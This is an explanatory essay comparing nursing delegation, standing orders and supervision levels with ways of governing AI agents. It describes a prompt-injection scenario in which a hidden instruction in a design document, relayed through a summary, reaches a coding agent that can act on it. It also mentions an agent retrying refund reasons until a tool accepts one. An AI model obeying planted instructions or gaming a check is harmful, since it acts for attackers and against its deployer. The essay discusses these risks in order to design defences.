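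Pharmacists have an easier job in one respect, because they can usually check a technician's filled bottle against the prescription before the patient receives it. They can then catch a wrong drug or label however the mistake happened. The pharmacist is also responsible for the choice to delegate, which in Idaho must meet the prudent-person standard. Some of an agent's work can be checked in the same way, such as a spreadsheet that has to match a set of invoices. In a negotiation, however, the other side has already heard whatever the agent said by the time a person reviews it.

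The table compares where responsibility falls. The last column extends the professional rules by analogy and is not settled law.

| What was at fault | Nursing | Law firm | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision to hand down the task | The nurse, and the employer if its policy wrongly allowed it | The lawyer who handed it down | Whoever gave the instruction, and the deployer if it wrongly allowed the task |
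| The choice of delegate | The employer, the nurse, and a delegate who accepted work beyond their competence | The managing and supervising lawyers | The deployer, and the developer if it misdescribed the system |
| The performance | The delegate, and the nurse if instructions or follow-up were poor | The lawyer, if they ordered or ratified the conduct, failed to stop it in time, or supervised badly | The deployer, developer or user, depending on what each could have prevented |

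An aide who accepts work beyond their competence shares the blame, so the aide has a reason to refuse it. An AI agent has no licence or job to lose. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a conceptual framework from Google DeepMind, warns that agents may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request because their training inclines them to please people and follow instructions. A deployer therefore cannot count on an agent to turn down work it does badly.

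### When the delegate passes the work on

Under the nursing guidelines, a person who has been delegated a task may not delegate it to someone else. An aide who cannot finish a task, or needs help with it, must tell the nurse immediately, and only the nurse may decide who else can do it. The nurse can also take the task back at any time. ANA and NCSBN reason that because the nurse is responsible for the task, the nurse must choose who does it and give the directions.

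AI agents often do the opposite. The client-intake agent in the Oregon State Bar's example, for instance, creates its own sub-agents. Computer scientists try to keep such chains of delegation safe through attenuation, the principle that authority may only shrink as it passes from one agent to the next. An agent that can read and edit a folder may let a sub-agent read it, but may not give the sub-agent access to a folder it cannot open itself.

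*Overlaying Governance*, published in June 2026, describes software that checks the whole chain each time an agent requests access. It keeps a live record of who has delegated to whom, and it grants a request to open a file only if:

1. an unbroken chain of delegations links the agent to a human who is allowed to open the file;
2. every condition on that chain still holds, such as an expiry time;
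3. the agent is currently active in the part of the organisation that the file belongs to.

In the paper's example, a developer named Alice delegates authority to a planning agent until midnight. The planner lets one sub-agent read design documents and another write to the code repository. Someone has hidden an instruction in a design document to push the repository's contents to production. The reading agent may well treat the instruction as legitimate, but it has no access to the repository, so any attempt to follow it fails.

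The paper proves that if the organisation's existing access rules are well formed, no agent gains access unless all three conditions hold. In the largest test, with about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took under 7 milliseconds. The average check took 2.2 times as long as without the agents.

But the proof shows only that no agent can do more than the human at the top may do, not that each agent has less authority than the one above it. Enforcing that requires a definition of "less", which the paper leaves to whoever writes the organisation's policy. Folders are easy to compare, since a subfolder is smaller than the folder that contains it. It is much harder to say whether "answer customers' complaints" is a smaller authority than "offer refunds up to $50". The software also protects only the systems that consult it.

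It also cannot stop one agent from misleading another. Alice's reading agent could pass the hostile sentence to the planner in an innocent-looking summary. The planner could then instruct the coding agent, which does have access to the repository. No agent would have exceeded its authority, yet the attacker's instruction would have reached an agent able to carry it out.

A deployer can also limit how many times agents may pass a delegation on, a bound that *Overlaying Governance* calls K. With K set to 0, the agent cannot pass it on, which is the nursing rule. Tomašev and colleagues would instead let some agents delegate but restrict which permissions each one may grant. They point out that an agent can be capable of a task without knowing enough to judge whether another agent is capable or trustworthy. Such an agent might have to ask an outside verifier to approve the transfer. Nursing makes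 a similar distinction, since an aide may be excellent with the meter and still have no authority to choose who uses it next.

Tomašev and colleagues also want responsibility to pass back up the chain. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B checks C's work and sends A a signed report on it. A holds B liable for any loss that C causes, and B seeks compensation from C. This resembles a builder's liability for a subcontractor and could work between companies. Liability has little effect when one firm's agent has created the other two, because none of the three owns anything with which to pay compensation.

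For long chains, they propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. Under the first option, a company would have to take on the liability, since software cannot pay damages. The second option is close to what an aide does when she goes back to the nurse.

### A chain with three links

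Suppose a nurse at a day-surgery clinic asks an agent to book follow-up visits for twelve patients who had hernia repairs on Monday. The nurse can read the patients' full charts and change their care plans. The work then passes through three links:

1. The nurse gives a coordinating agent the patients' names, phone numbers and operation dates, along with permission to book visits in the clinic's calendar until Friday.
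2. The coordinating agent gives a scheduling agent the phone numbers and the free appointments, with permission to reserve them.
3. The scheduling agent lets a messaging agent text the twelve numbers and record each reply as yes, no or a request for another time.

One patient replies, "Thursday is fine. It's gone red and hot around the cut, is that normal?" The messaging agent records a yes.

Each link in the chain had less authority than the one before it, and each request would have passed the checks in *Overlaying Governance*. The signed report would also have been accurate in stating that twelve messages were sent and twelve replies recorded. But the patient may have an infection that the nurse does not know about. In some circumstances, a human aide phoning the same patients would have had to report the change.

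A capable AI model would probably recognise the warning signs, even without knowing about the operation. But the messaging agent had no way to tell the nurse, because the scheduling agent had given it only three possible answers to record. The clinic was right to limit what each agent could do, but it should have let every agent, however far down the chain, report a problem to a human.

The nurse could reasonably delegate booking visits, but should have said what to do with replies about symptoms, if the system allowed such an instruction. The clinic bears more of the blame because it let agents delegate twice more without a way to refer matters back to the nurse. The developer shares the blame if its product discarded part of a patient's message and the developer had not warned the clinic that it would.

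The clinic could prevent a repeat by sending the nurse every reply that contains more than a date or a time. It could also set K to 0 and have the coordinating agent do all the work itself. That would lose less information between agents, but the agent reading strangers' text messages would also hold the patients' names and operation dates, so a hostile message could do more damage.

### What nursing bodies say about relying on AI

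The American Nurses Association held a meeting on AI in nursing on 22 April 2026 and then published a consensus report. According to *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Pennic, 2026), the report makes nurses the final authority in all care decisions. It warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and treats knowledge of AI as a basic professional requirement. It also describes an "accountability vacuum", because nobody has settled how liability divides among the nurse, the institution and the developer, so nurses could risk their licences when care influenced by AI goes wrong.

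These positions are in tension. If nurses have final authority over everything, they are also the obvious people to blame, even for a system that someone else chose. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which people have little real control over an outcome and mainly serve to absorb liability.

The association's report also says that opaque "black box" systems are incompatible with professional accountability, and that nurses must understand how a system generates its outputs. Taken strictly, that requirement would rule out large language models, whose outputs even their developers cannot fully explain. The American Academy of Nursing's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* distinguishes transparency from explainability. Transparency means clear information about how a system works, what data it uses, and its purpose and limitations, while explainability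 means understanding the reasons for a particular output. The Academy wants both, but a hospital can already demand transparency from a vendor.

In its statement, the Academy says that AI should support nurses' clinical judgement, not replace it. It also notes that a 2025 Oregon law bars non-human entities, including AI agents, from using nursing titles. The ban does not itself determine what work an AI system may do.

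More specific guidance is only beginning to appear. In 2025, Zhong, Spector and colleagues found in *Advancing nursing regulation in the digital era* that guidelines on AI written for nursing remained scarce in the United States, and warned that the gap put patients and professional accountability at risk. Most of the researchers work for the nursing boards' national council. The Texas Board of Nursing's position statement on AI includes recommendations for nurses, their employers and nurse educators.

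### Answering for a delegate one cannot judge

One objection to applying this model to AI agents is that people cannot meaningfully answer for a delegate whose competence they cannot judge. A nurse who delegates a finger-prick test has probably done hundreds of them and can tell whether an aide is doing it properly. Few nurses can assess an AI model that way. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 300 nursing schools in which only 17% of programmes offered coursework on generative AI.

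Bar associations reply that those who cannot judge a tool should not use it. An American Bar Association opinion, quoted by the D.C. Bar, requires lawyers to have a "reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of their AI tools. The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion* describes a New York lawyer who filed a brief citing non-existent cases that an AI tool had produced. The court imposed sanctions even though the lawyer said they had not understood how the tool worked. The decision seems fair, since any lawyer can look up a case. But that reasoning does not help a nurse whose AI system has left something out of a summary, because the nurse may have no reason to look for the missing information.

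Tomašev and colleagues propose that people delegate only work whose results someone can verify, and break larger tasks into parts until that is possible. The delegator then needs to judge only the result, not the model. This works better for code with good tests than for patient care whose effects appear weeks later. It also depends on people keeping the skill to judge results, which they may lose once agents do most routine work. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an agent could do, to keep them in practice.

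*Accountable partial understanding* questions whether delegators ever had the understanding that the objection demands. People trust colleagues without inspecting their neurons, because they can question them and because contracts, licences and legal duties give those colleagues reasons to be careful. Human colleagues also tend to say when they are unsure, whereas AI models can sound equally fluent whether or not they have good grounds for an answer.

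The paper proposes building similar supports around software. An organisation would set limits on what it relies on a system to do, keep evidence that people can inspect, and name who is responsible. It would also record what it still does not know, make sure someone can act on the information, and keep all this up to date. For the surgery clinic, that might mean naming the person who accepted the risk of a missed infection and repeating the tests whenever the developer updates the model.

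This is a good answer for a hospital, which can test a system before using it, much as it already tests aides and keeps the results on file. It is a weaker answer for the individual nurse. The guidelines leave delegation to the nurse's discretion, and a nurse who thinks an aide is unsuitable should do the task personally. If the hospital makes an agent the only way to book a follow-up visit, the nurse has no such choice. The hospital has then decided to delegate and should answer for that decision.

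## Standing orders: authority given in advance for stated conditions

Hospitals and health departments often delegate through standing orders. These are written instructions, signed before any particular patient arrives, that let someone act whenever stated conditions are met. For example, a nurse may start replacing a patient's potassium when a blood test shows it is below a set level, without first calling a physician. Many people who deploy AI agents would similarly like to decide once what the agent may do, instead of approving each case.

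### Standing orders and their relatives

An ordinary order covers one patient, for whom a physician has already chosen a treatment. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, acknowledges in its guidance for hospital inspectors that hospitals have no standard definition of a standing order (CMS, 2013). Its own test is who starts the treatment. If a nurse may begin treatment without a physician's order for that patient, the document is a standing order, whatever the hospital calls it. A printed menu from which a physician picks drugs is not a standing order, because nothing happens until the physician chooses. By the same test, an AI agent needs a standing order if it pays refunds itself rather than drafting them for a clerk to approve.

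A collaborative practice agreement leaves more to the delegate than a standing order, which usually authorizes one action under one set of conditions. A prescriber signs the agreement to let a pharmacist or nurse start, change or monitor treatment within set limits, so a pharmacist might choose among several drugs and adjust the dose over months. States don't always distinguish between the two. Tennessee supplies naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, through a collaborative practice agreement that serves the same purpose as a standing order, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Characteristics of Statewide Naloxone Distribution Mechanisms* (2024).

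In England, a nurse who is not a qualified prescriber generally needs a signed prescription, a patient-specific direction or a patient group direction to give a prescription-only medicine, according to Londonwide LMCs' *Patient Group Directions Patient Specific Directions* (2021). The first two are for identified patients. A patient group direction covers a defined group, such as adults due a particular vaccine, without identifying its members in advance.

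A patient group direction is the closest British equivalent of a standing order, but it has stricter limits on who may act. NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, describes the users as named, authorised and registered health professionals. The UK government's *Patient group directions* lists the eligible professions, from midwives to paramedics, and an AI agent belongs to none of them. NICE's *Patient group directions* also advises services to treat most patients individually and to keep group directions for limited situations. Utah has been more willing to give software this kind of authority, and its acne pilot uses preapproved treatment pathways.

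### What a valid order contains

By May 2024, 29 American states had issued statewide standing orders for naloxone, the Network for Public Health Law found. Montana DPHHS's *Montana Statewide Standing Order for Naloxone Opioid Antagonist* (2026) runs to three pages. In condensed form, it provides as follows:

1. Who may act: a pharmacist.
2. For whom: anyone at risk of an opioid overdose, anyone in a position to help such a person, and listed groups such as first responders and probation officers.
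3. Under which conditions: the recipient belongs to one of those groups. They need no training and no prescription of their own.
4. What the pharmacist may supply: at least two nasal sprays of 4 mg, or at least two prefilled syringes with devices that turn the drug into a mist.
5. Exclusions: none by age or illness.
6. What to record: the recipient as the patient and the State Medical Officer as the prescriber, along with the usual pharmacy records. The pharmacist also keeps a copy of the order.
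7. When to call for help: the directions for each product tell the user to call 911.
8. Signature and expiry: the State Medical Officer signed the order on 29 December 2025, and it expires on 31 December 2026.

Other orders need more exclusions. The Mississippi State Department of Health's *Mississippi Statewide Opioid Antagonist Standing Order* also covers nalmefene, a similar drug, but only for people aged 12 or over. In Britain, *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012, Schedule 16* requires a patient group direction to state, among other things, the period it covers, the medicine, the clinical situations in which it applies and the patients to exclude.

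American hospitals must also follow a federal rule, 42 CFR 482.24(c)(3), which appears in eCFR's *Condition of participation* (2021). They may use standing orders only if:

1. the medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy have approved them;
2. the orders agree with nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines;
3. the same people review them regularly for usefulness and safety;
4. a practitioner responsible for the patient promptly dates, times and signs each use in the patient's record.

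CMS requires each standing order to include specific criteria for starting treatment, such as a diagnosis or a clinical condition, and the order must not require staff to make decisions outside their scope of practice. Resident physicians can act without such criteria because they are already physicians. The order therefore has to be more specific when the delegate has less authority of their own. Hospitals may never use a standing order to restrain or seclude a patient.

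The practitioner signs after the treatment has started, except for influenza and pneumococcal vaccines, which need no signature. Practitioners may refuse to sign if they think the treatment was unnecessary, but by then the patient may already have had it. AMA's *Are standing orders for routine care prohibited?* (2026) also warns that insurers, including Medicare, may refuse to pay if no physician has evaluated the patient.

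### What happened when staff acted under protocols

Researchers have tested protocols, which work much like standing orders, with patients on mechanical ventilators. Staff want to take patients off the machine as soon as it is safe, because long ventilation brings complications such as pneumonia. *Effect on the Duration of Mechanical Ventilation of Identifying Patients Capable of Breathing Spontaneously* (Ely et al., 1996) reports a trial of 300 adults, randomly assigned to two groups. Staff screened both groups daily. In the intervention group, patients who passed the screening then tried breathing unaided for two hours, and staff told the physician if they completed it.

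Those patients spent a median of 4.5 days on the ventilator, against 6 days in the other group, although they were sicker to begin with. Complications, such as having to put the breathing tube back in, affected 20% of them and 41% of the other group. Both groups spent about the same time in intensive care. But physicians made every clinical decision in both groups, including when to stop ventilation. The protocol mostly ensured that someone ran a test and told the physician the result. The message itself may also have mattered. Rubenfeld's *Weaning physicians from weaning* reports that an investigator told each physician in person that the patient had an 85% chance of staying off the ventilator for 48 hours.

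A trial the following year gave staff more authority. Nurses and respiratory therapists took patients off the ventilator under a protocol (Kollef and colleagues, 1997, *A randomized, controlled trial of protocol-directed versus physician-directed weaning from mechanical ventilation*). Among 357 patients, ventilation averaged 35 hours with the protocol and 44 hours under physicians' direction, according to the trade report *Protocols just as effective as physicians*.

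The advantage disappeared in a unit with plenty of physicians. Krishnan, Moore and colleagues (2004), in *A Prospective, Controlled Trial of a Protocol-based Strategy to Discontinue Mechanical Ventilation*, assigned 299 patients by whether their hospital number was odd or even. Median time on the ventilator was 60 hours under the protocol and 68 under usual care, a difference that could easily be chance, and death rates were similar. Staff did use the protocol, screening patients on 86% of the days they should have. But the unit had about 9.5 hours of physicians' time per bed per day, compared with 3.5 to 4.7 in three earlier trials. Krishnan and colleagues suspect that protocols help mainly when physicians are too busy with unstable patients to notice that a stable one is ready to breathe alone.

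More recent evidence supports the early trials' findings but is not strong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Nurse-led weaning protocols*, reviewed six studies and found that ventilation was 1.78 days shorter on average when nurses led weaning. The studies' results varied widely, and all three randomised trials had a high risk of bias.

The largest effect came from a looser arrangement. Victor, Lynch and colleagues (2018), in *A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Blood-Pressure Reduction in Black Barbershops*, enrolled 319 Black men with high blood pressure at 52 barbershops in Los Angeles. In some shops, barbers encouraged customers to meet a pharmacist, who prescribed drugs there under a collaborative practice agreement with the customer's doctor. In the others, barbers encouraged customers to live more healthily and see a doctor. After six months, systolic pressure (the higher of the two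 readings) had fallen by 27.0 mm Hg in the pharmacists' group and 9.3 in the other. Three men in the pharmacists' group had a kidney injury, which resolved when they stopped one of the drugs. The improvement lasted to 12 months, according to *A qualitative analysis of post-hoc interviews with multilevel participants*.

These pharmacists had a preferred sequence of drugs, but they could substitute others when a patient's condition called for it. They had doctoral degrees and special training in hypertension, and regularly reviewed each case with specialist physicians. They saw each man about seven times in six months and tested his blood after every medication change. About 40% of the men had no doctor to sign the agreement, so one community physician supervised their treatment.

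The trial is good evidence for this whole package, but it can't isolate the effect of the agreement because no group had pharmacists who needed a physician's approval for each prescription. Victor and colleagues also note that other differences between the groups may have exaggerated the benefit.

The ventilator trials suggest that giving AI agents authority in advance is most useful for routine cases that would otherwise wait too long for a busy person. They don't show that a protocol can replace clinical training, because everyone who acted under one was a trained professional. Most of the protocols' conditions were also instrument readings, which patients had little reason or ability to falsify.

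### A standing order for refunds

Suppose an online kitchenware shop takes three days to answer complaints and wants an agent to deal with the simple ones. Following the pattern of Montana's order, the shop might write:

> The refund agent may refund an order of up to $50, to the card used to pay for it, if the parcel is lost or the goods arrived broken. It may not refund gift cards, or any order the shop has already refunded. It must pass a case to a clerk if the customer has had two refunds in the past 90 days, if the customer mentions an injury, or if this standing order does not cover the case. It must record the order number, the reason and the evidence. This standing order is signed by the head of customer service and expires in six months.

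A clerk could follow that as it stands, but for an agent, the shop also has to decide where each fact comes from and what happens when a condition fails.

| Condition | Source of the fact | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| The order cost $50 or less | The shop's order records | A clerk decides |
| It is not a gift card, and the shop has not refunded it | The shop's order records | The software refuses |
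| The customer has had fewer than two refunds in 90 days | The shop's payment records | A clerk decides |
| The parcel is lost (no scan for ten days), or the goods arrived broken | The carrier's records for a loss; the customer's message and photograph for breakage | The agent explains the returns policy |
| Nobody was hurt | The customer's message | A clerk takes over at once |

The agent reads the message and decides whether the customer is reporting a loss, a breakage or something else. If the reason qualifies, the agent calls a refund tool. The tool is ordinary software that looks up the price, the refund history and, for a lost parcel, the carrier's scans, then pays the original card. The agent never chooses the amount or the destination, so misreading the message can't send $5,000 to a stranger. Only breakage and injury depend on how the agent interprets the message.

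A customer whose $18 mug arrived with a cracked handle would get a refund in seconds. If a customer wrote that a $34 kettle "came apart and scalded my hand", the agent would pass the message to a clerk, even though the price is under the refund limit.

A hospital needs its nursing and pharmacy leaders, as well as its physicians, to approve a standing order, and the shop could likewise ask its finance and fraud staff to approve this one. The shop could also set a maximum number of attempts, as Arora and colleagues suggest. Without one, an agent whose refund request fails might keep trying different reasons until the tool accepts one.

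### Cases the author did not foresee

Suppose a supplier sends the shop a batch of kettles with weak handles. Over a week, 60 customers report a broken kettle and the agent refunds them all. Each refund complies with the standing order, but nobody notices that the shop should stop selling the kettle. The agent may handle each conversation separately, with no memory of the others. A clerk who had read ten of those messages in a morning would probably have told someone.

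Hospitals depend on people to notice such cases. CMS requires treatment under a standing order to be medically appropriate for the particular patient, even if the patient meets the written criteria. In the trial by Krishnan and colleagues, physicians could bar a patient from the screening, and they withdrew ten of the 154 patients in the protocol group.

The shop can't rely on an agent to notice in the same way, but it can have software count refunds. For example, the software could pause refunds for a product and alert a clerk after ten refunds in a week. A limit on the day's total payments would catch some problems that affect many products at once. Both limits would make some honest customers wait, and the shop would have to guess the right numbers. The order also sends cases it doesn't cover to a clerk, which is safer than letting the agent improvise. But if the order covers only a few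 situations, the clerks will be nearly as busy as before.

### Conditions that need judgement to recognise

Most of the conditions in Krishnan and colleagues' ventilator protocol were numerical. Staff put a patient back on the ventilator if the heart rate rose by about 20 beats a minute and stayed there for five minutes. They also did so if the patient showed "marked distress", which no instrument measures but a trained nurse can usually recognise.

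For the refund agent, the difficult word is "broken". A customer writes, "The lid wobbles and it's smaller than it looked." The shop could define "broken" as cracked, missing a part or unable to work. That would make decisions more consistent, but it would turn away this customer, whose pot may well be faulty. Alternatively, the agent could refer doubtful cases to a clerk, but this takes staff time and helps only if the agent recognises that a case is doubtful.

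Sometimes it is better to accept a vague condition. Montana's order lets a friend with no training give naloxone for an overdose that is only "reasonably perceived". The drug does little to someone who has not taken opioids, whereas a delay could kill someone who has. The shop can make a similar comparison. An undeserved refund for an $18 mug is a small loss, so the agent can give the customer the benefit of the doubt. Missing an injury is far worse, so the agent should refer any mention of a burn or a cut to the clerks, even if most of the cases they have to read turn out to be trivial.

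### Orders that nobody revises

A standing order can become outdated when the facts behind it change, such as when the shop's prices rise, a new carrier scans parcels less often, or the developer replaces the AI model. CMS expects hospitals to review each order about once a year and check whether it still matches current guidelines, whether it has caused preventable harm, and whether staff have followed it. In March 2026, CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) revised many other parts of its hospital guidance but did not change this part.

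An expiry date forces someone to review a standing order, though they may not review it closely. Mississippi's naloxone order runs for a year from 2 March 2026. It requires pharmacies to keep a copy signed by the State Epidemiologist, but the State Health Officer signed it. The wording may be left over from an earlier version.

Expiry also interrupts the service if someone forgets to renew. Pharmacies in Wisconsin used to re-enrol in the state's naloxone order every year. ForwardHealth's *Pharmacies Can Now Re-enroll in Statewide Naloxone Standing Order for Pharmacists* explains that the August 2025 version has no end date, which should make it easier for pharmacists to supply the drug. Oregon Health Authority's *State of Oregon Statewide Standing Order to Dispense Naloxone HCl* (2024) instead lapses when the physician who signed it revokes it or leaves the post, so somebody in office is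 always responsible for it.

For an agent, the shop should have the refund tool enforce the order's expiry date and review the order whenever the model changes. Arora and colleagues recommend repeating the accuracy tests and also the tests of what the agent may do alone and when it must call a human. A new model could be better at reading complaints but worse at referring injuries. Thorough testing takes time, though, and developers may release new models every few months.

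### People who supply false facts

Hardly anyone has a reason to lie to get naloxone in Montana, where anyone in a position to help a person at risk can have it. Refunds give people more reason to lie. A customer whose mug arrived intact can write that it was broken and attach a picture of a cracked one, which an AI image generator can produce in seconds. The agent will pay because it is following its standing order exactly, so the customer doesn't need to hide instructions in the message.

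People also lie to clerks, but an agent is easier to exploit at scale because it answers at any hour and may respond to the hundredth identical story as it did to the first. Someone who finds wording that works can reuse it or post it online.

The best remedy is to take the deciding fact from a source the customer can't alter. Arora and colleagues recommend that an organisation specify which sources an agent should trust and which prevails when they conflict. For a lost parcel, the shop can trust the carrier's scans over what the customer says. This will be unfair when a driver has marked an undelivered parcel as delivered, so the customer needs a way to reach a clerk.

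No independent record can confirm that a mug is broken. The shop could ask for the mug back before paying, but the postage might cost more than the mug, and honest customers would have to repack broken china. The shop might therefore require returns only for goods above $25 and accept some fraud below that.

Limits on each customer keep losses down only if customers can't easily pose as several people. Under the shop's order, one account can collect at most $100 in 90 days, so a fraudster with a hundred accounts could collect $10,000. A daily limit on all refunds would stop the fraud sooner, but the fraudster might use up the limit by noon and leave genuine customers waiting until the next day. A clerk could also check a sample of refunds afterwards, which would reveal patterns but rarely recover the money.

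Accepting some fraud is reasonable when each lie costs $18. It would be reckless if a standing order let an agent that pays suppliers update a supplier's bank details whenever the supplier asked by email, because one false message could divert every later payment. The organisation should have someone phone the supplier on a number already on file before the change takes effect. This may delay a genuine change by a day or two, and the agent can't complete the task alone.

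## Supervision tiers: how closely the work is watched

A standing order specifies in advance what a delegate may do, but someone still has to watch how the delegate does it. For health workers, the law often sets out where the supervisor must be during the work and how much of it they must check afterwards.

### Where the supervisor must be

Medicare pays for many diagnostic tests only if a physician, or another practitioner whom state law allows, supervises them at the required level. The federal rule defines three levels in eCFR's *Diagnostic x-ray tests, diagnostic laboratory tests, and other diagnostic tests*. Under personal supervision, the physician is in the room. Under direct supervision, the physician is in the office suite and can step in immediately. Under general supervision, the physician need not be present but still directs the work overall and is responsible for training the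 staff and maintaining the equipment.

Nursing regulators use some of the same words differently. The Washington State Board of Nursing has three levels of supervision for a registered nurse who delegates to an assistant, and all three require the nurse to have assessed the patient first.

| Where the supervisor is | Medicare's term | Washington's term |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, or within sight and hearing of the patient | Personal | Immediate |
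| On the premises and quickly available | Direct | Direct |
| Elsewhere, after giving directions | General | Indirect |

Definitions of the same term can also differ in what the supervisor has to do. A draft of Wisconsin's nursing rules, posted by the Wisconsin Hospital Association (2024), defines general supervision as regularly coordinating, directing and inspecting another person's practice. Medicare's definition does not mention inspection, so "general supervision" of an AI agent could mean reading its work every week or never reading it, depending on the definition used.

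Medicare now counts a supervisor on live video as present for direct supervision, except for certain surgical services, but doesn't count one on the telephone. According to Part B News' *Virtual direct supervision still an option if telehealth waivers end*, the change became permanent on 1 January. A supervisor on video may notice something the assistant has missed, whereas one on the telephone hears only what the assistant thinks to mention.

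### How states supervise nurse practitioners

The American Association of Nurse Practitioners' *State Practice Environment* sorts states into three groups. In full-practice states, nurse practitioners diagnose, treat and prescribe under the authority of the nursing board alone. Reduced-practice states require them to have a career-long collaborative agreement with another health provider, or limit where they can do some of their work. Restricted-practice states require career-long supervision, delegation or team management by another provider. Becker's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (2026) lists 27 states and Washington, D.C., as full practice, 12 as reduced and 11 as restricted.

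Missouri is a restricted state that uses the usual supervision tools. According to KBIA's *Restrictions drive Missouri nurse practitioners to neighboring states* (2026), a physician may supervise at most six advanced practice nurses and must be within 75 miles of them. The physician spends a month supervising each nurse in person before the nurse can prescribe independently. After that, the physician reviews 10% of the nurse's charts and 20% of prescriptions for controlled drugs every 14 days. AANP notes that the limit of six counts full-time equivalents, so one physician could supervise twelve nurses who work half-time.

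The ratio is a rough way to give the physician enough time for each nurse. Suppose six full-time nurses each see 20 patients a day. In ten working days they produce 1,200 charts, and the physician must read 120 of them. At five minutes a chart, that takes ten hours every two weeks.

### Tiers for an AI agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. Its bookkeeper could supervise the agent in four ways:

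1. Approval before each act: the agent prepares each payment, and the bookkeeper approves it before any money moves.
2. Review of every act afterwards: the agent pays, and the bookkeeper reads through all the day's payments that evening.
3. Review of a sample: the bookkeeper checks one payment in twenty.
4. Intervention on alarm: the bookkeeper looks only when software flags a payment, for example because it is twice the usual amount.

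When a person supervises an AI agent, timing matters much more than distance. A bookkeeper sitting beside the server sees no more than one at home. An evening review can stop a mistaken payment if the bank holds payments overnight, but it may come too late to recover the money if the payment leaves at once.

The tiers also work together. When an alarm stays silent, either nothing is wrong or the alarm has missed something, and reviewing unflagged cases is the only way to find out which.

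For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers between August and December 2025 and found that health care systems sold as autonomous agents were working under near-total human oversight. Utah's prescribing pilots have since set out three phases of review, which become lighter as a system handles more cases.

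In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an AI classifier that checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve individual actions.

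People can still choose closer supervision for particular work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding and often runs three or four sessions at once. When the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he checks each action himself. Washington's nurses similarly choose the level of supervision based on the patient's condition and the assistant's competence.

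### Whether required supervision improves results

States that require supervision assume that it makes care safer. Researchers have instead mostly tested whether patients do worse when someone else replaces the doctor. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research, has published three large reviews on this.

*Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* (Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 18 randomised trials. Eight of the trials, with 36,529 patients in total, reported data on deaths. The estimated death rate was 4.8 per 1,000 patients with nurses and 6.3 with doctors. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.57 to 1.03, so nurses may have prevented some deaths or made no difference. Blood pressure was probably slightly better under nurses, who also spent longer with each patient.

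*Substitution of nurses for physicians in the hospital setting* (Butler, Kirwan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 82 randomised trials with 28,041 patients and found similar results in hospitals. The ratio of deaths under nurses to deaths under physicians was 1.03 (interval 0.87 to 1.21). The ratio for safety incidents, such as errors and complications, was 0.92 (interval 0.84 to 1.01), but that evidence was of low certainty.

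*Non-medical prescribing versus medical prescribing for acute and chronic disease management* (Weeks, George and colleagues, 2016) found that trained nurses and pharmacists who prescribed achieved results comparable to doctors'. The review covered 46 studies and 37,337 participants, according to WONCA's *Non-medical prescribers effective in management of chronic disease*. But NIHR's *Nurses and pharmacists can prescribe as effectively as doctors* notes that information on adverse events, which a supervisor would most want to prevent, was limited.

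These reviews are good evidence that trained nurses can do much of this work, but weak evidence about supervision, because they compare nurses with doctors rather than supervised nurses with unsupervised ones. In many of the primary-care trials, nurses could ask a doctor for advice, and Weeks and colleagues found that prescribers often had medical support available. Butler and colleagues included both nurses who worked alone and nurses supervised by doctors. Cochrane's *What are the effects of hospital care delivered by a nurse* reports no differences by the nurses' level of responsibility, but the trials also differed in their patients, specialities and types of nurse. Joan Carles March, a public health professor quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, advises caution for that reason.

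David Chan and Yiqun Chen's *The Productivity of Professions* (2022) was less favourable to nurse practitioners. It compared them with physicians in emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, which lets nurse practitioners work without a physician's supervision. Patients were not randomised, but whom they saw depended partly on how many nurse practitioners happened to be on duty, and Chan and Chen used that variation to compare similar patients. On average, the nurse practitioners did worse, but individuals varied widely in both professions, and some nurse practitioners did better than some physicians.

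The setting may explain the difference from the trials. Many of the trials concerned follow-up for a known condition, such as diabetes, while emergency patients often arrive without a diagnosis. Chan and Chen's results are a reason for caution about independent practice in emergency care. They don't show that supervision would close the gap, because the comparison was again with physicians, not with supervised practitioners.

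A company that uses AI agents could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning some tasks to approval in advance and others to later review, then comparing the harm. If serious errors are rare, the experiment would need many tasks. For example, if one task in 1,000 goes seriously wrong and closer supervision halves that rate, the company would need about 47,000 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A busy agent might complete that many in a few months.

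### Supervision that exists only on paper

Elizabeth Brake, a psychiatric nurse practitioner, ran one of the two mental health clinics within about 100 miles of West Plains, Missouri, until 2023. She told KBIA that a psychiatrist who never saw her patients would prescribe stimulants for them based on her reports. She left because of the rules, and the clinic closed. Brandon Forester, who owns clinics that assess veterans' disabilities, paid physicians about $26,000 in 2025 to comply with Missouri's requirements, often for little clinical involvement. In a 2023 survey by the Missouri Nurses Association, some nurses reported fees as high as $52,000 a year.

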